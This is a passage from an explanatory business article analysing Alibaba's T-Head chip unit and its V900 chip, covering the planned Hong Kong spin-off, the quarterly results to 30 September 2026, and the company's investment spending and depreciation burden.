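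Qwen may also help reduce the cost of later chips. According to 理財周刊, Qwen3.8-Max worked on its own for more than 60 hours in one experiment, called chip-design tools over 10,000 times and shrank a bus, the module that carries data between parts of a chip, by 42% without losing performance. If the bus took up 5% of the silicon, the whole chip would shrink by only about 2%, so the method would have to work on many other modules to lower costs much.

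Outside sales are a second source of income. But The Next Web noted in May that Alibaba had not disclosed T-Head's chip prices, and without them outsiders cannot work out T-Head's revenue or whether it is profitable.

Alibaba has confirmed that it will spin off T-Head and list it separately in Hong Kong, and market rumours suggest the listing will raise $2 billion to $3 billion, according to 信報's *晶片丨馬雲罕見露面 現身平頭哥總部* (2026). The same report described photographs circulating online of Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, on a rare visit to T-Head's headquarters in late November. A prospectus would normally disclose T-Head's revenue, largest customers and dependence on suppliers, from which investors could learn more about the business than they did from the launch.

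A listing could raise Alibaba's share price if investors valued T-Head more highly as a separate company. It also gives Alibaba a reason to promote the V900, since a chip unit with "the most powerful AI chip in China" is easier to sell to investors. Plans for the listing were public by May, four months before Eddie Wu made the claim.

### The November results

Alibaba's results for the quarter ending 30 September, published on 19 November, show strong demand for the kind of computing the V900 is meant to supply:

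| Quarter ending 30 September 2026 | Billion yuan | Growth on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Group revenue | 271.5 | 10% |
| Group adjusted EBITA | 32.6 | 260% |
| Cloud and computing revenue | 61.0 | 53% |
| AI products | 17.9 | More than 100% |

EBITA is profit before interest, tax and amortisation (the gradual write-off of intangible assets). Its 260% growth overstates the improvement because heavy spending on fast delivery had depressed EBITA a year earlier. The group figures come from 中金在线's *港股异动丨阿里逆势涨近3%，季度业绩全面超预期，净利同比大增213%* (2026) and the cloud figures from 凤凰网科技.

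Cloud revenue from outside customers grew even faster, by 64%, so Alibaba's own use of its cloud doesn't explain the growth. Revenue from AI products was 12.4 billion yuan in the previous quarter, according to 理財周刊, and rose 45% to about 18 billion. That was at least double the revenue of a year earlier, so AI products accounted for at least 9 billion of the roughly 21 billion yuan increase in cloud revenue.

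None of these results came from the V900, which wasn't on sale. Customers want more AI computing and are paying for it, which supports the business case for the chip, but the results can't show whether the V900 will supply that computing more cheaply than the alternatives.

Investors reacted more to the launch than to these figures. Alibaba's shares rose nearly 3% to HK$82.90 at one point the next day, while the wider market fell. Eddie Wu's forecast on the earnings call of slower cloud growth next year may have limited the gain.

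Alibaba's spending is a greater concern. Its three-year investment budget of 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) averages about 32 billion a quarter, almost as much as the group's adjusted EBITA. Eddie Wu expects to exceed that budget, according to 理財周刊. In August Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of new shares, enough for about seven months of spending at that rate. The expected proceeds of the T-Head listing would pay for two months at most.

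Shareholders disliked the August sale, and Alibaba's shares fell 8.5% in a day, cutting its market value by HK$201 billion, two and a half times the amount raised, according to 信報's *阿里收挫8.5% 蔡崇信吳泳銘斥逾億掃貨*. Eddie Wu and the chairman, Joe Tsai, together bought about HK$120 million of shares that day, equal to 0.15% of the amount raised. Analysts took the purchases as a sign of confidence.

理財周刊 raises concerns about depreciation, the yearly charge for equipment wearing out or becoming obsolete. If Alibaba spent the full 380 billion yuan on equipment and wrote it off evenly over five years, the charge would be 76 billion yuan a year. At the September quarter's rate, AI products bring in about 72 billion yuan a year, before electricity, staff or any other cost. This comparison overstates the burden, because some of the equipment will serve ordinary cloud customers and buildings last much longer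 than five years. But AI revenue will have to keep growing quickly for the investment to pay off, and cheaper chips would help only if Alibaba can get enough of them.
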